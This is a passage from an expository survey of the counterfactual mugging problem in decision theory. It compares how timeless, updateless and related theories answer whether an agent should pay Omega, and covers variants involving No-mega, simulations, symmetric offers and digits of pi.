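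Bongo quoted Nesov's explanation of why a timeless agent gets the transparent boxes right. Looking into the box rules out the possibility that its contents are different, but the agent's decision also influences Omega's earlier prediction, and the agent can use that influence to "regenerate" the possibility. Bongo wondered whether the agent could regenerate heads in the same way. This seems unlikely, because even if Omega had predicted a refusal, the coin would still have landed tails.

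In a third reply, a commenter appealed to the theory's definition and thought it would be strange if time stopped a timeless agent from winning. If the agent pays, its past self has an expected gain of $4,950 and its present self loses $100, while if it refuses, both get nothing. But only the abstract computation is timeless, and the formula still uses probabilities that reflect what the agent knows. Treating the output as a whole policy doesn't help either, because with the coin fixed at tails, the policy of paying is still worth −$100.

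The 2010 report also suggests refusing to pay. In a passage on imperfect simulations, Yudkowsky states the guiding principle as "to update probabilities appropriately", and says that a solution would have to be rejected if it assigned high probability to a world known to be improbable. An agent that still gives heads an even chance after seeing tails appears to do this.

The strongest evidence that the theory is merely unfinished is that it recommends paying if the graph is drawn a certain way. The graph would include both results of the toss, each with a weight of one half, and make the agent's output a parent of both the payment after tails and the prize after heads. The usual calculation then gives paying an expected value of $4,950.

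In the discussion under the alien abduction post, a commenter said that a suitable graph could make a timeless agent agree with any updateless decision, but that the theory does not reach these answers naturally, so someone has to add the extra dependence from outside. When another commenter asked to see the graph for counterfactual mugging, the first explained that it would show what the agent cares about, including the counterfactual world, rather than what is real. The second objected that this changes the agent's utility function. An agent that cares only about the real world would still refuse to pay, and almost any theory can imitate another if its user may change what the agent wants.

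The first commenter replied that a natural enough translation between the theories could still be informative, but did not provide one when asked. Without one, the critics have the stronger argument. Anyone who draws the heads branch into the graph at half weight has already assumed that the agent should ignore the toss, which is the point in dispute.

### The agent as Omega's simulation

Armstrong noticed another way for a timeless agent to conclude that it should pay. If Omega predicts by running a simulation, the simulated agent also hears that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears this may therefore be either the real agent after tails or a simulation run after heads. The simulated Omega would be lying about the toss, which conflicts with Omega's reputation for honesty.

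Suppose Omega runs a single simulation, and only after heads. The agent then thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying costs the real agent $100 if the agent deciding is real and earns the real agent $10,000 if the agent deciding is simulated, for an average gain of $4,950. An agent that cares about its real counterpart's money should pay whenever it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above about 1%. This reasoning also works for a causal agent, as it does with the transparent boxes.

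In one counterexample, the cost rises to $101, the prize falls to $100, and Omega runs two simulations after heads. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the three copies gives itself a two-thirds chance of being a simulation. It values paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, or about +$33, so it pays. But the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $101, or −$0.50, so an agent that played repeatedly would steadily lose money.

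The person defending the simulation argument replied that the two simulations must share the credit, because the real agent receives a single prize only if both pay. If each is credited with $50, paying has an expected value of about −$0.33, and the agent correctly refuses. This repair cancels the weight that the second simulation had added.

The argument also makes the answer depend on things that should be irrelevant. Suppose Omega makes its prediction without simulating anyone, but the agent's friend Bill creates a copy of the agent whenever the coin lands heads and has the copy hear Omega's request. A causal agent still refuses, because Bill's copy has no influence on Omega. A timeless agent pays, because it might be Bill's copy and so can't be sure that the coin landed tails, and its output determines Omega's prediction. If Bill stops making copies, the timeless agent refuses, even though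 Bill has no effect on Omega's offer or on what either policy is worth.

The argument also does not help if Omega predicts without simulating the agent, for instance by checking which decision theory it follows. A timeless agent that knew this would again refuse to pay.

### A predictor who rewards refusers

In a comment on Nesov's post, Caspian objected that some other predictor might reward the opposite behaviour. Caspian's example was No-mega, a predictor as honest as Omega. No-mega predicts whether the agent would have paid Omega if the agent had never met No-mega, and gives $10,000 only to an agent who would have refused. No-mega asks for nothing, so the agent has no decision to make when they meet.

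One reply was that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared. Defenders of paying cannot easily use this reply because, as a later commenter pointed out, it is inconsistent to update on Omega's arrival but not on the coin. The agent's answer to Omega also affects what No-mega gives it in situations where Omega never appears, so any calculation made before the agent observes anything has to include No-mega.

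Caspian proposed doing this calculation with a magic box. No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A commenter who set the cost at $1,000 found a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31.

Another commenter thought the objection had little force because the two predictors are about equally likely to exist, but equal probabilities favor refusing. If p is one half, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475, because No-mega always rewards refusers while Omega rewards payers only after heads. A better reply in the same discussion introduces a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid Omega and nothing to one who would have refused. If this predictor is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out,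 and Omega's offer makes paying the better choice. An agent with good reason to expect No-mega in particular should still refuse.

Timeless decision theory gives a different reason for refusing. A timeless agent who holds the coin fixed at tails refuses even when certain that No-mega does not exist.

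## Updateless decision theory and whether an agent should pay

An agent following Wei Dai's updateless decision theory keeps the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and responds to each observation in whatever way is best according to those probabilities. It therefore still considers the case where the coin lands heads, whereas timeless decision theory holds the coin fixed at tails.

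### Dai's program for counterfactual mugging

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the agent as a program, S. Its input is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and its output is an act. The world is a larger program that runs S. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it has a list of possible world programs, each with a fixed weight. For each available act, it works out how every program on the list would run if S gave that output for the present input. It then chooses the act with the highest weighted utility.

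The agent's choice can have consequences even in a program that never runs S, if that program contains a predictor whose output matches that of S. Dai left estimating these consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. With heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's version, they do the following:

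1. Give the agent a balance of $100.
2. If the coin landed tails, run S on the input "tails", and subtract $100 if it pays.
3. If the coin landed heads, run Omega's prediction of what S does on the input "tails", and add $10,000 if the prediction is that it pays.

| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

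An agent that has seen tails still gives each run a weight of one half, so it pays.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says the agent should pay because its decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight. Dai's agent has the heads universe on its list from the start, whereas in timeless decision theory somebody had to add that branch to the graph by hand.

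### When updating makes no difference

An agent that never updates can still act as if it had learned from evidence. Dai illustrated this with an urn containing five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. After one red ball is drawn, four of the remaining nine are red, so the agent's best output is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates.

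The updateless agent reaches this answer without ruling out any draws, including those that began with a white ball. In those draws S never receives the history "red", so its answer to that history cannot affect the score.

The general condition is easy to state. Write π(o) for the act that a policy π prescribes after observation o. In ordinary problems, the value of the policy in advance is

Σ over observations o of: P(o) × (expected utility of π(o), given o)

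Here the policy doesn't affect the chance of each observation, and the payoff after an observation depends only on the act prescribed for it. The agent can therefore maximize each term separately. The best act for each observation is the one an updating agent would choose after making that observation.

In counterfactual mugging, the act prescribed for tails appears in two terms. Paying costs $100 in the tails term and earns $10,000 in the heads term, but an agent that updates on tails drops the heads term. The transparent boxes violate the condition in a different way, because the policy changes the chance of seeing a full box.

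The condition can also fail without an unusually accurate predictor. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so an updating Alice doesn't do it. But Bob decides whether to steal based on what he expects her to do. If he would rarely steal from someone who follows through, an updateless Alice takes revenge even though it does her no good. The same reasoning gets the traveller out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker.

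### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai's 2009 agent looks for the best output for the input it has received, while its outputs for other inputs are calculated separately. Dai found that this can go wrong and posted a fix on 19 February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

The example was a game for two identical copies of an agent. They have the same goal but receive different inputs, and they succeed only if they give different outputs. Each copy can consider what would happen if it answered "1", but that depends on the other copy's answer. Although both run the same code, their inputs differ, so neither can infer the other's answer from its own.

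The repaired theory compares complete policies, such as "answer 1 to the first input and 2 to the second". Both copies run the same search, arrive at the same policy and give the answer it assigns to their own input. They need a fixed rule for breaking ties, since the reverse policy is just as good. Such a rule would not be enough to fix the 2009 version, because even if both copies preferred one of the two arrangements, neither could show that its own answer would produce that arrangement.

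In a LessWrong version with a coin, the agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount after the other result. The 2009 agent may ask for $10 if its prior leads it to expect that answer from its counterpart that saw the other result. The repaired agent always asks for $20. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has only one observation to act on, so both agents pay.

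In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory, which took the idea of choosing policies from updateless decision theory. Barnett explains in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that they kept the causal graphs of timeless decision theory and the idea of setting the output of the agent's decision function. Dai did not endorse the graphs, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong.

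### The argument for paying

The general argument for paying has three premises: paying is the best policy to choose in advance, a foresighted agent would adopt that policy, and what is rational should not depend on whether the agent had a chance to bind itself first. It follows that Nesov's agent should pay even though it had no such chance.

Few people dispute that paying is the better policy before the toss, unless the agent has a special reason to expect a predictor who rewards refusers. Whether an agent would commit to paying in advance depends on its decision theory and on when it is asked. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and simulating it. According to LessWrong, a causal agent will commit to paying if asked before the scan, because the commitment will affect the simulation. After the scan, it will refuse to commit, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An evidential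 agent will commit at any time before it learns the result, as long as it thinks its choice is correlated with the simulation.

Foresight therefore helps a causal agent only before the scan, an arbitrary cut-off like the one Yudkowsky's self-rewriting agent had at 7 a.m. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would preserve their own properties over time. Such results can show that an updateless agent would not choose to change, but they don't give a causal agent a reason to become updateless after the scan.

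The argument has to depend mostly on the premise about binding, because Nesov's agent first hears of the deal after it has lost the coin toss. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) examined the contrary view of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They held that if a decision theory brings disaster only on agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the theory.

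The main example is an apple that Satan cuts into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Eve values each piece by its size, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking a large but finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

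Meacham replied that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes the problem by adding options. Knowing everything would help her too, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice because it harms only agents who don't know everything. The excuse would work if every theory failed without binding, but some don't. Meacham described a "committal" rule, under which an agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility according to the agent's initial beliefs and desires. Eve can follow this rule without willpower or an earlier promise. The rule is close to Dai's theory, which appeared three months later, but does not refer to programs or logical outputs.

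This makes the premise about binding plausible but does not establish it. Meacham concluded only that predictable disasters count against standard decision theory, and allowed that some form of that theory might still be the best available. The committal rule also has strange results. Under that rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to start drinking once there. The case for binding is also stronger for Eve than for Nesov's agent. Eve ends up worse off than if she had declined every piece, whereas an agent that refuses Omega after tails keeps $100 and loses nothing it could still have had.

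The traditional reply to the argument is that a good disposition can require an act that the agent now has no reason to perform. Barnett gives an everyday counterexample to the principle that if precommitting is rational, so is behaving as though one has precommitted. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. Preregistering was rational because it turned a loss of $50 into a gain of $50. But someone who cannot remember whether they preregistered should not join as if they had. If the probability that they did is p, joining has an expected value of $100p − $50, so it makes sense only if p is at least one half.

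The gym example refutes the principle in its general form, because preregistering lowers the price but acting as though one had preregistered does not. A defender of paying can do without the general principle. Omega rewards agents who would pay, whether or not they ever made a commitment, so an uncommitted agent who would pay gets the same prize after heads as a committed one. Barnett argued that a theory of policies can also give the right answer about the gym.

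*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, posted in March 2024, argues more directly for refusing. An agent that can commit to a policy in advance should do so, and will then pay because refusing is no longer available. But the post argues that an agent "born into" the problem should not pay, because once it knows how the coin landed, the other branch does not exist and the agent has no motive to choose as if it did.

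The post holds to this even when updating leads to a certain loss. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday, then put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she cannot tell which awakening she is in. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If she treats waking up as evidence for tails, small sweeteners make each bet attractive when offered. But if she takes them all, she loses about $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails. The post recommends that Beauty commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet or, if she can't commit, take the later bets as well, because by then she has reason to think tails more likely.

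That is consistent, but readers who cannot accept a guaranteed loss now have a reason to doubt updating, one that counterfactual mugging doesn't give them. A commenter under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* added that many agents would rewrite themselves as updateless if they could, so most agents would eventually descend from ones that had. If updating were correct, hardly any agents would then reason correctly, which the commenter thought would be odd. The commenter was unsure what to conclude, and the prediction doesn't settle what an agent that never rewrote itself should do.

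In *Coherent Care* (2026), Abram Demski defends paying by contrasting advice with design. An adviser takes the agent and its current beliefs as given and looks for its best act. A designer puts a decision procedure into the complete problem, including the parts where Omega imagines the agent's response, and measures how well the procedure does on average. By the designer's measure, the agent should pay. Demski rejects the objection that the adviser and the designer are answering different questions. On Demski's view, an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice should not set those decisions against one another.

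But an agent that has seen tails may not share the goals of the version of itself that would have seen heads. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai noted that updateless decision theory implicitly assumes an agent without indexical values, which are values that refer to the agent's own position, such as wanting money for oneself in particular. Humans seem to have such values. An agent that cares about its counterparts in both branches has a straightforward reason to pay. An agent that cares only about the version now facing Omega can accept that its earlier self would have wanted it to pay, but still question why that earlier self should decide.

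### Paying when both sides of the coin win

A LessWrong commenter proposed a symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging to show that agents who ignore their counterfactual selves do worse. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the opposite result.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
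| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that never pays gets nothing. The commenter could not think of a case in which an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual self was certain to do better.

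Critics agree that the agent should pay here, but point out that it has a selfish reason to do so. The same computation produces its answers to heads and to tails. If the agent pays after tails, it would also have paid after heads, so Omega gives $10,000 to the agent that actually exists. A timeless agent cooperates with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. In Nesov's problem, however, the actual agent gains nothing by paying.

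One defender accepted this and changed the sums, so that Omega asks for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. The agent can no longer assume it would answer both requests alike, and may have to compare whole policies. But always paying still leaves it $9,900 richer after heads and $9,800 richer after tails. An agent could therefore adopt every policy that benefits it whichever way the coin lands and still refuse to pay Nesov's Omega. The variant does defeat one simple argument for refusing, that an agent should never consider what it would have done in a branch it knows to be unreal.

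### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose Omega keeps the same terms but replaces the coin with a digit far into pi, with odd standing in for tails. An agent that has never calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so if it plans ahead, it would again want to commit to paying. But if the digit is odd, the case where Omega gives the prize is mathematically impossible, whereas a coin could have landed the other way.

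Under the 2009 theory, the agent sets aside what it observes but not what it can calculate. If it can calculate the digit, it finds that no run of the program awards the prize, so it refuses to pay. If it can't, it gives each possibility a weight of one half and pays. More computing power therefore makes the agent do worse by the standard that recommends paying, because calculating the digit has the same effect as updating on an observation.

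To avoid this, the agent would have to disregard some facts it can prove. It cannot disregard all of mathematics, since it needs arithmetic to work out what paying is worth. Paying also looks foolish if Omega uses the first digit of pi, because the agent's designer already knew that 3 is odd. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that it was unclear how to make the most obvious version of this idea work.

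Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) lists a related problem about bargaining. A commenter there imagined one AI system offering another a trade involving a universe where the millionth digit of pi is even. Calculating the digit shows that no such universe exists, so there is nothing to trade. If the digit were too far out for either system to calculate, both might treat odd and even as equally likely and agree to a split.

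### Which beliefs should never change?

The same difficulty affects the original coin. If the prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, updateless decision theory recommends refusing to pay. Someone who builds an agent after seeing the coin land has no motive to give it a prior that leaves this fact out. Whether the theory recommends paying therefore depends on the prior the agent starts with, which the theory does not specify.

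Meacham suggested three candidates for the initial beliefs that should guide an agent: those it actually started with, those it ought to have with no evidence at all, and those an ideal subject would start with in its situation. The first makes the answer depend on accidents of the agent's early life. Philosophers disagree about whether the second would be the same for everyone. Meacham also considered the objection that it isn't reasonable for an agent to be guided by beliefs it has since revised, and replied that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current beliefs, the objection assumes standard decision theory. On this view, the committal rule is justified to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct. This standard is little help with counterfactual mugging, because people's intuitions about the case conflict.

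*Coherent Care* acknowledges that an updateless agent's need for a prior is a drawback, since causal and evidential agents need only their current beliefs. Dai has grown doubtful too, writing in 2023 of being "really not sure" that updateless decision theory was on the right track. The 2025 list includes the theory itself among ideas that have problems.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for money repeatedly on the basis of the same coin toss. If each request has the same terms as Nesov's, an agent with a fixed prior pays every time. After a hundred requests it has lost $10,000, and it will keep paying even though the coin has already landed tails.

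One compromise is to update the agent's prior gradually on its observations, so that the agent pays at first but eventually stops. Demski has also argued that an agent may reasonably refuse a finite number of muggings before it learns to pay. Neither proposal settles what Nesov's agent should do, since it meets Omega only once and its choice depends on whether its prior already includes the result of the toss.
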